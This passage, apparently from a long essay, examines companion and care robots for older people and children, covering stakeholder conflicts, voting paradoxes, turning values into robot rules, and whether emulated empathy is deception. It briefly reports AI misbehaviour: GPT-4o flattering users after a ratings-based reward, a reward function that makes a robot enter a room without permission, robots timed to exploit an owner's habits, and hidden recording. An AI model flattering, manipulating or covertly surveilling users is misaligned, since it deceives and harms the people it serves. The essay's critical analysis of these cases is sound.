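One objection is that all friendships change people. Ruth's sister has shaped her tastes since childhood, and nobody discounts Ruth's affection for her because of it. If influence alone made approval worthless, people's approval of their human friends would be worthless too. A robot that got Ruth interested in opera would have done her a favour, even if she had said beforehand that she hated opera.

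The objection is right about influence in general, but Ruth's sister, unlike a companion robot, gets tired, has troubles of her own and sometimes needs Ruth to listen. She also gains little from keeping Ruth on the phone until midnight, whereas a company might earn more from an owner who can't give up her robot. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking "how can you not fall in love with" a companion that is always there and never criticises.

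How a person's preferences change therefore matters more than whether they change. Kirk and colleagues accept influence through relevant information and sound argument when the user wants it. They also want systems to help people recognise patterns in the relationship that they would reject on reflection. They admit that legitimate changes of preference are still hard to separate from undue influence. Some cases are fairly clear, though. If the robot plays Ruth an aria and she asks for another, that is acceptable. If it has learned to start its best stories at five to eight, it is exploiting her, even though she enjoys them.

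Ruth's later approval should count as evidence of success, but it isn't enough on its own. The robot's developer could tell her how her evenings have changed and what the robot did to change them, then ask whether she is still content. If the explanation dismays her, her earlier satisfaction was a poor guide. It is more reassuring if she is unbothered, though her existing fondness for the robot may influence her answer.

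It would help to ask a future owner what she wants before the robot arrives. She couldn't predict how much she would enjoy its conversation, but she could say whether she would want to be told if she stopped phoning her sister. People can probably answer questions like that better than questions about their future tastes.

Ruth could also spend a few weeks without the robot, as some of the children did, and then say whether she wants it back. She may be lonely or distressed without it, and Nagata and colleagues warn about the effects of removing a robot from vulnerable people. The decision should therefore be hers, and she should be promised that she can end the break early. If she starts ringing her sister again and still wants the robot back, her approval deserves more weight than any rating she gave while it was in the room.

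## Whose wishes count when people disagree?

A companion robot usually affects several people, and they want different things from it. If Ruth asks for her robot back after a few weeks without it, her sister may wish she hadn't. The sister doesn't own the robot and has never lived with it, but most of their phone calls have stopped because of it.

The user wants company on her own terms. Her relatives want to know that she is safe, and paid carers want help with their work without being monitored. Visitors may not realise that the robot is listening. The manufacturer wants to sell robots, and the state may hope to spend less on care. The buyer, who is often not the user, also expects something for the money. In Japan, for example, the government subsidises care facilities that buy robots (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026, *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*). A resident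 may therefore live with a robot that her care home chose and taxpayers helped to buy.

Unless someone else decides how much each person's wishes count, a programmer probably will. In *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues write that programmers often decide how a robot chooses between possible actions, sometimes just by listing them in order in a file. That usually works for a robot with one narrow task. But a companion robot for an older person has to respect her freedom of choice and also follow her doctor's care plan. If she refuses her afternoon walk, the order of two lines in a file could determine whether the robot drops the subject.

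### Autonomy first

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, propose an order of priority for such conflicts. They developed it for ACCOMPANY, a European Union project that adapted a mobile robot called Care-O-bot as a home companion for frail older people living alone. The robot could fetch things, give reminders and call for help after a fall. They list six values that it should promote:

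- **Autonomy:** setting one's own goals and choosing how to pursue them
- **Independence:** carrying out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources
- **Enablement:** having the means to achieve them
- **Safety:** being able to avoid pain or harm
- **Privacy:** acting on one's choices unobserved
- **Social connectedness:** regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet

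A robot can support a person's autonomy while reducing their independence. If it fetches a woman's tea whenever she asks, it carries out her choices, but she may gradually lose the ability to fetch tea herself.

Sorell and Draper argue that autonomy should normally come first. They start from how people treat younger adults. A middle-aged man's family may disapprove of his new partner, but they have no veto, even if his daughter cooks his meals and does his laundry. Old age alone doesn't change this, and neither does forgetfulness or difficulty walking, since younger people with the same problems still run their own lives. Anyone who wants to overrule a mentally capable older person therefore has to justify it.

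A robot should not follow every instruction from its user. If a user told a lifting robot to drop her from a balcony, it should refuse, because it couldn't tell whether she was competent to make that decision. But the threshold for interfering should be high. Someone who would rather be bruised for a week than stay in his chair should be free to get up, and to switch off the robot's reminders about his walking frame. If the robot detects a flood, it can cut off the water, but it should then ask the user, rather than somebody outside the home, what to do next.

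Sorell and Draper's argument is weaker about carers. They consider the objection that a daughter who gives up much of her own life to look after her father should have more say in the risks he takes. They reply that they did not have to weigh autonomy against heavy dependence, because ACCOMPANY's intended users had only moderate physical disabilities. This reply limits where the framework applies but doesn't answer the objection, which could still arise because frail people often become frailer and a companion robot may stay with them for years.

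### Louis and the fall alarm

The same two researchers then tested whether other people shared their priorities. For Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, partners in France, the Netherlands and Britain helped to hold 21 focus groups. The 123 participants were older people, relatives or friends who cared for them, and paid carers. Without seeing the framework, they discussed four invented cases:

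- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and should walk more. She ignores the robot's prompts but tells her nurse that she is moving about.
- Frank, 89, has a monthly conversation about fishing with one old friend. His daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum.
- Nina, 70, has been irritable since a stroke. Her robot withholds help until she says please, which infuriates her.
- Louis, 75, falls about once a week and recently lay on the floor for several hours. His daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them to every fall and to block the sites where he loses money at poker. He objects to both.

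Most participants looked for a solution that everyone could accept. The older people tended to suggest compromises, such as Frank trying the forum before rejecting it. Relatives and friends relied on persuasion, and paid carers on negotiation. One participant said that changing people's minds sometimes took "fair means and foul", and suggested opening the forum in front of Frank and pretending to have pressed the wrong button. A robot that did this would be deceiving its user.

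When talking failed, participants generally thought that the older person's wishes should prevail. Louis's alarm was the main exception. Every group mostly felt that the robot should summon help if he needed it, whether or not he agreed. Many would give him time to get up first, and one suggested raising the alarm after he had been in the same spot for ten minutes. He could perhaps choose whom the robot called, but it had to call someone. Participants were less sympathetic to his family about the poker. They thought a limit on his stakes might be justified if he was getting into debt, but not to protect his family's inheritance.

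The result is closer to the original framework than it might seem, because Sorell and Draper had already accepted that a robot might sometimes report a fall against its user's wishes. Louis's objection was also fairly narrow. He didn't want his family rushing round every time he fell, because he could usually get up. An alarm that sounds only when he can't get up would meet most of that objection.

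The focus groups were a fairly easy test of the six values, however. Draper and Sorell wrote the cases to bring out conflicts between those values, then looked for the same values in the transcripts and found no need to add others. They acknowledge that the cases almost certainly biased the results, and that a robot that expressed affection might have prompted people to mention other values.

Participants often assumed that the user had agreed to the robot's rules before it arrived. Draper and Sorell think it reasonable to hold people to such an agreement, as long as they know what the robot can do, have a say in which functions they get, and know how to refuse. But people may not agree freely if the alternative is a care home. One participant assumed that nobody had told Marie to choose between the two. Another wanted users to sign a statement that they were accepting the robot instead of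 going into a care home. A signature given on those terms might show only that the person wanted to stay at home.

### A camera in the bathroom

Carers can also disagree among themselves. Kim, Choi and colleagues interviewed caregivers and medical staff while designing Dori, a robot for frail people living at home (*A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, 2022). They are a different team from the Kim and colleagues who had experts rank the social values of care robots. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* summarises how the caregivers and medical staff responded to two dilemmas.

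In the first case, an older person needs a camera in the bathroom to detect falls but wants privacy. Medical staff worried about the person's dignity and thought filming should stop immediately on request. Caregivers thought they needed to observe the person to do their work, even if it meant some loss of dignity and autonomy. Perhaps they expected to be blamed for a fall that nobody noticed.

Kim and colleagues used these answers to change how the robot senses people. Its software analyses the movement of a person's joints in the camera images and does not store the footage, so a caregiver can learn that someone has fallen without anyone keeping a film of her in the bath. This gives caregivers much of what they wanted, but it does less for a person who asks the robot to stop. The camera is still there, and the joint data might show how long she spent on the toilet. The interviews also left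 out older people, who would have to live with the camera.

The two groups reached similar decisions in the second dilemma, in which an older person doesn't take medication despite the robot's reminders. Reminders themselves are fairly uncontroversial. The German Ethics Council cites a representative survey in which three quarters of respondents approved of a robot that reminded people to take medication, eat or drink. Deciding what the robot should do after a refusal is harder, and the answer presumably depends on the medicine. A survey announced on Robohub accounted for this by asking which actions a robot could take for each of several possible consequences to the patient's health.

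Draper and Sorell would let the robot raise the alarm if missed doses became dangerous. Otherwise, they think doctors should need Marie's consent before using the robot's records to check what she tells them. Patients without robots can mislead their doctors about their tablets, and Draper and Sorell see no reason why Marie should lose that freedom because she has a robot.

### Why a vote may not settle it

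A team could let the people affected vote on which quality matters most. Suppose a resident, her daughter and a nurse rank three qualities as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Autonomy | Company | Safety |
| Daughter | Company | Safety | Autonomy |
| Nurse | Safety | Autonomy | Company |

The resident and the nurse prefer autonomy to company, the resident and her daughter prefer company to safety, and the daughter and the nurse prefer safety to autonomy. Each option therefore beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century.

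Voting in rounds would produce a winner, but the result would depend on which pair came first. If the group starts with autonomy against company, autonomy wins and then loses to safety. If it starts with company against safety, autonomy is the final winner, and if it starts with safety against autonomy, company is. So whoever arranges the votes can choose the result. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second leaves all three qualities tied at three points.

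Circles like this may not be common. Three people can rank three qualities in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, and only 12 of these produce a circle. If all combinations were equally likely, a circle would occur in one case in 18.

Voting can also go wrong when there is no circle. Like averaging, it favours the larger group, so two more nurses who agreed with the first would put safety ahead of both autonomy and company. Dignum and colleagues warn that a majority decision may be socially accepted without being morally acceptable. They propose a discussion in which people say which values each option helps or harms, explain why, and then rank the options again. The daughter might reveal that she put autonomy last because her mother once fell on the stairs, in which case adding a second handrail might help more than voting again.

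### What the alternatives cost

With a fixed priority, everybody knows in advance which value takes precedence, and testers can check that the robot follows it. But if autonomy always came first, a trivial preference would outweigh preventing a broken hip. Sorell and Draper avoid this by making an exception for serious harm, so their proposal combines a priority with a threshold for harm.

A minimum threshold guarantees some of each value and leaves the rest to the user. The law sets some minimums, and a ten-minute fall alarm would be another. Somebody still has to choose the number, and the focus groups did not agree on one. An alarm after two minutes might bring Louis's family round for nothing, while one after three hours might come too late to prevent another bladder infection like the one he got from his last long wait. Minimums can also conflict. A robot can't guarantee both that it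 will never sense anyone in the bathroom and that it will notice every serious fall there.

A user's veto goes further in protecting her choices. Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, argues that home robots for competent older adults should never act paternalistically, which would seem to require something close to a veto. But other people may have to deal with the consequences. After Louis's long wait on the floor, his daughters-in-law took turns staying with him for several days. The user might also lose her robot if she uses the veto, since many participants in the focus groups thought that an authority could reasonably take it back from someone who wouldn't cooperate. Draper and Sorell warn that an abusive carer could force a user to turn off the monitoring that would expose the abuse.

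The user's veto also does not protect honest carers from surveillance. One Dutch carer feared that the robot could be "programmed at all times to turn against me". Draper and Sorell reply that a robot's recordings resemble a human carer's memory, and that the danger depends on who can access them. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because an employer can replay a recording but not a carer's memory.

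Individual settings work well when a choice affects only one person. In the Swiss nursing home, one resident was happy for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission, and a setting could satisfy both. In a shared lounge, though, a setting couldn't satisfy both a person who wanted conversation and one who wanted quiet. Settings also make testing harder, since ten on/off settings allow 1,024 combinations. And the relative who bought the robot may be the one who sets it up, so the user gets her relative's preferences instead of her own.

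Redesign is the most attractive option when it works, as with the delayed fall alarm, because nobody has to give up much. But a new design takes time and money, and it may only make the conflict less obvious, as the camera that stores no film does. Some conflicts have no technical solution. If a daughter wants to know everything her mother tells the robot and her mother wants it kept secret, one of them will be disappointed.

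For a capable adult living alone, it seems sensible to look first for a redesign that resolves the disagreement, set a few minimum protections against serious harm, and let her decide everything else. This is much harder when the user has dementia or is a child.

### When the user cannot decide alone

Sorell and Draper limit their framework to older people who can make their own decisions. But according to a paper published by the Austrian Federal Chancellery, companion robots are intended mainly for people who have dementia or are in palliative care. Many people who live with these robots may therefore fall outside the framework.

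Dementia weakens the case for always putting autonomy first, because that case depends on the user being able to decide as well as a younger adult. Participants in the focus groups thought that failing mental abilities might justify giving less weight to someone's choices, especially risky ones. Those choices would still carry some weight. A woman who can't judge whether she would get lost outdoors may still know that she doesn't want a robot in her bedroom. She could keep her veto over the bedroom while the robot alerted a carer if she went out. Someone would have to assess her ability to make each kind of decision, and reassess it as her condition changes.

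Agreements made in advance also become less reliable. She might have agreed to night-time checks two years ago and now be terrified when the robot comes in. Enforcing the agreement would respect a choice she no longer remembers, but it would frighten her every night. Her fear is a good reason to stop the checks and send a person instead. A relative who takes over her settings may also have paid for the robot, or may hope to inherit her money, so it would be safer to have someone else approve any change that reduces her privacy.

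The argument that adults may make their own mistakes doesn't apply to children. Participants generally disapproved of a robot that tried to improve Nina's manners, but many parents would be delighted if a robot taught their seven-year-old to say please. Draper and Sorell also criticise robots that coax older people with "let's do it together". If an adult doesn't like walking in the rain, offering to get wet with her ignores her objection, though a small child might find the same offer encouraging.

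Parents will therefore control most of a young child's settings, which leaves her with less privacy. A fifteen-year-old needs more privacy than a five-year-old, so a robot that stays in the family would have to give the child control in stages. Even a young child needs some protection from her parents' control. If she tells the robot that her father hits her, and the robot reports everything to him, it makes her less safe. The manufacturer has to decide whom else the robot could alert, and it can't leave that decision to a family vote or to a setting that her father controls.

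## How does a word such as "empathy" become robot behaviour?

Even after people agree on whose wishes count, an engineer knows little about what to build. A nursing home may decide that its robot should be empathetic and that residents' wishes come first, but somebody still has to choose how long the robot waits after knocking and what it does if it finds a resident in tears. This work, called operationalisation, turns a value word into rules, behaviours and measurements that a machine and its testers can use.

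### Values, norms and requirements

The Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2024) describes a tool for this, the values hierarchy, in *Design for values*. Values are at the top and are the most general statements of what is desirable. Norms come next and state what respecting a value means in a particular setting. Design requirements, which an engineer can build to, are at the bottom. Any level can have sublevels, so a quality such as discretion fits in as a fairly general norm, below privacy and above the rule about corridors.

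Before moving down the hierarchy, a team has to decide what it means by the value. Van de Poel calls this conceptualisation, and he finds at least three conceptions of informational privacy in the moral and legal literature. They lead to different robots, even for something as small as a remark about back pain:

- If privacy is secrecy, the robot should record as little as possible about its owner's back and delete it soon.
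- If privacy is control, she decides who may hear about it, and the robot needs some way for her to change her mind.
- If privacy means that information stays in its proper setting, the robot may tell her physiotherapist but not her neighbour, and somebody has to work out those expectations beforehand.

The next step is specification, in which the team translates the chosen conception into norms, and then into requirements, for one setting. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European farming-technology project, points out that neither translation is a logical deduction. Its example begins with autonomy, from which it develops a norm against steering people's decisions and then requirements such as showing users the pros and cons of each option. Those requirements might suit farm software, but a companion robot that met them by listing the pros and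 cons of everyday choices, such as having a second cup of tea, would soon irritate its owner into switching it off.

Sometimes the people affected supply the requirement themselves, including details an engineer could not work out from the value alone. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* reports that residents of the Swiss nursing home didn't mind a robot overtaking them in the corridor, but wanted it to pass on their left, adjust its speed and give a signal. The value here is safety, and the norm is roughly that the robot must not startle anybody who might fall.

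A team can also read the hierarchy upwards, asking what each requirement is for. Suppose the specification requires the robot to wait 30 seconds after knocking. If the wait is there because a resident with a walking frame needs that long to reach the door, the team knows what to measure and when to change the number. If nobody can explain the wait, the number was probably a programmer's first guess.

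### Two residents and a closed door

The two Swiss residents disagreed about how the robot should enter their rooms, but both were talking about privacy. One was content with a knock and wanted the robot to explain briefly why it was there and come in, so that the resident could see who it was. The other said it should not enter without permission.

| Level | First resident | Second resident |
|---|---|---|
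| Value | Respect for privacy | Respect for privacy |
| Norm | Let people know who is coming in and why | Enter only with the person's agreement |
| Requirement | Knock, explain, open the door and come into view | Knock, ask, and open the door only after a "yes" |

When a resident calls "come in", the two rules produce the same behaviour. They conflict when nobody answers, because the first requires the robot to open the door and the second forbids it. Silence is common in a nursing home, where a resident may be asleep, in the bathroom, without her hearing aid, or on the floor after a fall.

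Van de Poel distinguishes four things that stakeholders can disagree about: whether a value is relevant, how much it matters compared with others, how to conceive of it, and how to specify it. These two residents agree that privacy is relevant, and neither said that it mattered less than getting to therapy. But they may conceive of it differently. The first seems to see an intrusion as a stranger appearing without explanation, while the researchers took the second resident's remark as a wish to control personal space. If the second resident cares about control in general, the team should expect the same preference about conversations and records, and this resident did expect the robot to keep confidences. If the disagreement is only about doors, a setting for doors is enough.

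Even with a setting for each resident, the robot needs a default for new residents. One method from value sensitive design sorts features into "flows", which most stakeholders want, and "dams", which some strongly oppose. Designers normally include the flows and avoid the dams. Here, knocking is a flow and entering without permission is a dam, so the robot should ask before entering by default. This is only a small inconvenience for the first resident, who just has to say "yes".

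Van de Poel also suggests respecification, or looking for another adequate translation of the same values that avoids the conflict. After a silence, the robot could leave the door shut and fetch a caregiver. Staff, relatives and residents might all accept that requirement for different reasons, such as courtesy or control. But it uses staff time, which the robot was partly meant to save.

### Four ways to write the rule down

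The engineer still has to put the requirement into a form the robot can use. The requirement for the second resident's door could take any of these four forms.

| Form | A line from the specification |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule | If there is no "yes" within 30 seconds of knocking, keep the door shut and call a caregiver |
| Reward function | +5 if the resident reaches therapy on time; −4 for entering without permission |
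| Planner | For this resident, privacy ranks above punctuality, and safety ranks above both |
| Written instruction | "Ask before you enter. If she doesn't answer, fetch a caregiver unless you have reason to think she is hurt." |

Anyone can read the fixed rule and check whether the robot obeys it. But residents won't always say "yes". They will also answer "mm", "who is it?" and "give me a minute", and the programmer has to decide beforehand which of these answers should make the robot open the door. Dignum and colleagues describe an alternative in which the surroundings enforce the rule, so the robot doesn't have to interpret the answer. A door that the robot cannot open, with a release button beside the bed, would protect the resident's privacy even if the speech recognition failed, although she would have to be able to reach the button.

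A reward function gives numbers to results, and the software learns or calculates which behaviour scores best. Suppose the robot gets 5 points if the resident reaches therapy on time and loses 4 if it enters when nobody answers its knock. If it goes in, the resident has a 90% chance of being on time; if it fetches a caregiver, the chance is 40%. Entering scores 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5 on average and fetching the caregiver scores 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the robot stays outside. If the home then raises the punctuality reward to 10 to reduce late arrivals, entering scores 9 − 4 = 5 and fetching the caregiver scores 4, so the robot walks in. It does so whenever the punctuality reward is above 8. Whoever raised the reward to keep therapy on schedule may not have considered the penalty for entering.

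A planner compares possible actions by the values they serve or harm. Dignum and colleagues point to an existing architecture of this kind for handling the conflict between an older person's choices and her doctor's care plan. At the door, the planner would rule out entering because it harms privacy, then choose fetching a caregiver over trying again later because that serves punctuality better. Because the ranking is strict, making punctuality more important would not change the result. The planner can also give the reason for its choice, which Dignum and colleagues want any social robot to be able to do.

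Like any fixed priority, the ranking needs a threshold, such as a thump, a cry or a missed meal. Without one, the tiny chance that silence means a fall would justify going in every time. Dignum and colleagues distinguish planners that reason about consequences from those that reason about whether an action is permitted. The second kind is easier to build for a robot at a door because it needs only the norm and the robot's next action, not a prediction of what will happen in the room, but it depends on someone having written the exceptions.

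### Instructions in ordinary language

A language model can interpret the written instruction, including "give me a minute", which is its great advantage over the fixed rule. But the model's developer has already trained it to follow a much longer document. OpenAI's Model Spec gives OpenAI's own rules priority, followed by the instructions of the company building a product and then the user's. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more on explaining reasons and cultivating judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions. Under it, Anthropic's model, Claude, may give emotional support but should care whether the person has other sources of it. A team might write something similar for a companion robot, although Anthropic wrote it for a model used mostly on screens.

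Google DeepMind has written constitutions for robots. An early one, from its AutoRT project in 2024, began with a rule against injuring people and also prohibited tasks involving humans or animals. The second rule was sensible for robot arms collecting training data in offices, but a companion robot could not follow it and still do its job.

Models do not always follow such documents. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model flattered users, although OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that models should not be sycophantic. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the training that kept flattery in check. This happened in a chatbot, but a robot running on the same model would have flattered its owner too, whatever its manufacturer had written about honesty.

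*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested compliance more systematically, by giving twelve leading models situations in which two legitimate principles conflicted. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and strong divergence tended to indicate a contradiction or ambiguity in the written principles. A companion robot's specification can have the same problem if it endorses both privacy and helpfulness but doesn't say what to do when they conflict, which leaves each model to decide.

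In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models on whether actions in described or pictured situations were acceptable. With the best constitution, generated and amended by software, the model agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with constitutions written by people or with none. Newer models may do better, but the questions concerned danger and undesirable behaviour, on which people agree more readily than on tact. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that a robot would leave a grieving person alone when it should.

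A sensible team would probably combine forms. The language model could interpret what the resident called through the door and choose the robot's words, while a fixed rule outside the model controlled the door. The robot could still enter if the model misinterpreted the resident, but not because of a persuasive argument about punctuality.

### Seeming warm and acting well

Researchers in human-robot interaction most often measure qualities such as warmth with questionnaires. In the Godspeed questionnaire (Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues, 2009), people rate a robot on five-point scales between opposites such as "unkind" and "kind" or "incompetent" and "competent". The scales cover how human-like, alive, likeable, intelligent and safe the robot seems. In the Robotic Social Attributes Scale, or RoSAS (Carpinella, Wyman and colleagues, 2017), people rate how closely 18 words apply to a robot.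 Six of the words, including "compassionate" and "feeling", measure warmth, six measure competence, and six, including "scary" and "awkward", measure discomfort.

Both are quick to use, and they let researchers compare robots. The impressions they record matter, because a resident who finds the robot scary won't want it in her room however well it follows the rules. But a robot that knocks, comes in without waiting and apologises in a gentle voice might easily score higher for kindness than one that waits outside in silence until the resident answers. This is especially likely if the person rating it met it only once, in a laboratory with no bedroom.

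People's impression of one quality can also affect how they judge another. *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* (Bakir and McStay, 2024) cites a study by Cohn and colleagues in which American adults thought a language model's information was more accurate and less risky when the model had a human-like voice, although the voice didn't change the information. A team that tuned its robot for high competence ratings might therefore improve the voice and leave the medication reminders as unreliable as before.

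To find out how the robot acts, testers have to set up situations and watch it. Van de Poel recommends checking whether a prototype realises the intended value when people use it as planned, and how it behaves when they don't. For the second resident's rule, testers would send the robot to the door many times, with answers ranging from a clear "yes" to silence, and count how often it enters without permission and how often it stays out after she has agreed. The tests should include awkward cases, such as a visitor who says "come in" on the resident's behalf, or somebody on television saying "yes".

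Behaviour counts are also limited because they record only what somebody thought to count. The robot might wait for permission every time but ask in a tone that makes residents feel they cannot refuse. Testers could discover that by asking residents, so the questionnaire is still worth giving, though it shouldn't be the evidence that the robot respects privacy.

### Concern without feeling

Empathy is harder to specify than privacy because the word ordinarily implies feeling, which the robot lacks. The card in the Swiss interviews defined empathy as sympathy for the suffering or distress of others. Taken literally, this is something no engineer can build and no tester could check for. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) uses a definition that engineers can work with, in which computational empathy refers to artificial systems that can simulate empathic responses by recognising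 people's emotional states and responding to them. This definition omits the feeling that links recognition and response in a person.

Bakir and McStay, who have worked on standards for such systems, make a similar distinction. Weak empathy is reading a person's state and interacting with them on that basis. Strong empathy adds fellow-feeling, solidarity and a sense of responsibility towards them. A machine can have weak empathy, and Bakir and McStay call it emulated empathy when a machine appears to have the strong kind.

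Much of what residents in the Swiss home wanted needs only weak empathy. They wanted the robot to ask how they were, notice their mood and react suitably. One said it should find out whether a person was in the mood for conversation at all. For a resident who seems low on the way to therapy, a team might write:

- **Norm:** respond to signs of distress in a way that suits the resident.
- **Requirement 1:** if she speaks less than usual or says that she is sad, ask once how she is.
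- **Requirement 2:** if she doesn't want to talk, walk on quietly.
- **Requirement 3:** if she asks for a person, call one.

Even the first step of this modest version is difficult. A therapist in the study explained that staff try at least twice to motivate a reluctant resident, and that the skill is in recognising whether the resident has decided or is still undecided and might respond to two more sentences. The therapist thought it would be sensational if a robot could do this, but doubted whether it could recognise the nuances. The scientific basis is also uncertain. The chair of IEEE's working group on emulated empathy wrote in IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?* that researchers still disagree about what an emotion is, and that people of different cultures understand and express emotions differently. It is therefore better for the requirements to refer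 to things the robot can observe, such as a second refusal, than to a state it has to infer, such as "wavering". The robot will then sometimes give up on a resident whom a good therapist would have persuaded, but that seems better than pressing a resident who has decided, since she has the right to refuse therapy.

Designers still have to decide what the robot should say. "I feel so sad for you" falsely claims that the robot feels sadness, a problem avoided by a question such as "Would you like to sit down for a minute?", which makes no claim about the robot.

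### Is it deception?

Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that a person who has an imaginary relationship with a robot deceives herself, and that this is wrong in itself because people have a duty to see the world as it is. *In the hands of machines?* (2006), which he wrote with Linda Sparrow, applies the argument to the care of older people. On this view, if a lonely woman feels better because she believes a robot cares about her, her comfort depends on a mistake, and it would be disrespectful to build a machine to cause that mistake. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, objects to the robot's expressions of concern themselves, because they trick users into thinking the relationship is mutual.

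The Sparrows' view is demanding. If a false belief is wrong however pleasant it is, a better script won't help, and the belief is still a problem when the user forms it without any encouragement. If people can mourn a vacuum cleaner, the objection applies to almost every robot. But the argument identifies a concern that satisfaction scores don't measure. Many people would not want to be happy because of a mistake about who loves them, and Gwen, who refused to put on a front for a robot dog, was presumably one of them.

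Mark Coeckelbergh replies that "deception" is the wrong word. As Bakir and McStay summarise him, the illusion of a social robot is a performance, like a magic show, that the designer, the machine and the user create together. A theatre audience is not deceived when an actor weeps. On this view, designers should ask whether the performance is ethically and technically good, and what it leads to.

The comparison with theatre describes many owners well. People thank Siri without supposing that it would be hurt if they didn't. But a theatre audience knows it is watching a show, and the show ends the same evening, whereas a companion robot performs in someone's bedroom for years. Bakir and McStay think that few people would confuse human empathy with the computational kind, but add that those few may be children and vulnerable people. Such people will be more common among users of companion robots,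 many of whom have dementia.

John Danaher goes further, arguing in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) that a robot could be a friend. People have no direct access to a friend's inner life, so they judge that a friend cares from what the friend says and does over time. If a robot consistently behaved the same way, its owner would have the same kind of grounds for calling it a friend. Danaher also argues, more cautiously, that a robot that falls short of the highest form of friendship may still offer a lesser kind worth having alongside human friends.

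The argument is weakest in assuming that the same behaviour gives the same grounds for believing that someone cares. When a sister rings every Sunday, her calls are evidence that she cares partly because they take effort and nobody programmed her to make them. When a robot asks about its owner's back every morning, an instruction or a reward could explain the question instead. Danaher can answer that upbringing and biology also shaped the sister's behaviour, and there is no agreed way to settle that dispute. His fallback position doesn't depend on settling it, and is probably enough for most companion robots, since their owners mostly want company.

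Danaher's later work on deception is more directly useful for writing requirements. Bakir and McStay report two of his categories. In superficial state deception, a robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as sadness when it delivers bad news. In hidden state deception, it conceals one that it has. The standard example is a robot that turns its head away, so that people think it cannot see them, while its other sensors keep recording. On this account, whether hiding something is wrong depends on the motive, but a resident undressing in front of such a robot probably wouldn't care about the motive.

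Each position leads to a different requirement for the same moment. Suppose a resident tells the robot that she misses her late husband.

| Position | What the robot may do | What the specification has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow and Sparrow | Practical help, such as offering to ring her daughter | The robot must not invite the belief that it cares, and the home should ask whether she needs a robot companion at all |
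| Turkle | Ask about him and listen, without expressing concern of its own | A ban on signals of feeling, including sighs and drooping ears |
| Coeckelbergh | Respond with sympathy, as part of a performance | A check that she knows it is a performance, and a look at what it does to her life |
| Danaher | Respond with sympathy, if its conduct is consistent over time | A ban on using warmth to conceal recording or a sales pitch |

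The last column contains less disagreement than the middle one. Everyone in the table would accept the ban on hidden recording, so a team can require every camera to stop when the robot's head turns away from the bed, even if the philosophical disagreement isn't settled. Van de Poel has this sort of agreement in mind, where people agree on requirements but not on the reasons for them.

Researchers also disagree about whether deception must be intentional. Sorell and Draper hold that somebody, such as the developer, must intend to create false beliefs. Sharkey and Sharkey think that a person who comes to believe that a robot loves her has been deceived even if nobody intended it. A team following Sorell and Draper could settle the question by showing its design notes, whereas one following the Sharkeys would have to find out what owners believe. That is more work, but the team would learn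 something about the robot.

### What the standards ask for

IEEE's *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (IEEE 7014, 2024) gives guidance on developing, deploying and retiring systems that try to emulate aspects of human empathy. On IEEE's project page, its working group says it covers technology that can identify, quantify, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states. That would include a companion robot that notices a resident's low mood or acts sad. The standard's stated purpose is to help designers promote human flourishing and protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation. It is therefore based on the assumption that people will build such systems, which sets it apart from the Sparrows' position.

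In February 2026, IEEE's standards board approved IEEE 7014.1, an extension for general-purpose AI products marketed as companions, assistants and the like (IEEE, *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy*, 2026). It appears to cover a robot that is sold as a companion and runs on a large language model. It contains 29 recommendations. According to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, these include being open about the machine's nature and limits, not exploiting emotion to keep people engaged, protecting children and vulnerable users by design, and never blurring the difference between performing care and feeling it. The lab's praise for the extension is not independent, because the lab supported the work and its member McStay chaired the working group.

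Bakir and McStay's paper shows how hard it is to turn the last point into a requirement. They wrote it while the extension was in preparation, and it gives only their own views. They recommend that a system should answer accurately when asked about itself, and should not feign mental states or report subjective experience in the first person. But they also accept that some deception improves the experience of using a system, and they propose testing whether a deception has real-world consequences or risks confusing anyone about what the system is.

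Read strictly, "I'm sorry to hear that" is a first-person report of a feeling, so the recommendation forbids it. Most people would hear it as ordinary politeness, though, and a robot that replied "noted" to news of a death would be tactless. A workable rule might permit such conventional phrases, forbid elaborations such as "I worried about you all night", and require a truthful answer whenever the owner asks whether the robot really minds. Somebody would still have to review the robot's movements, because Bakir and McStay count gestures as signals too, and a furry robot can signal sadness without speaking.

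These documents are voluntary, and McStay (2025) argues in *Emulated Empathy* that such soft law should work together with regulation. A manufacturer can also follow every rule about wording and still leave its customers with the wrong idea. An owner who heard "I'm a machine and I don't have feelings" on the first day may remember little of it after the robot has spent six months asking about her back. The developer could find out by asking her then whether she thinks the robot misses her when she is in hospital. If she says yes and is counting on it, the disclosure has failed, and the team should look again at how the robot says goodbye.

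## What happens to the qualities nobody listed?

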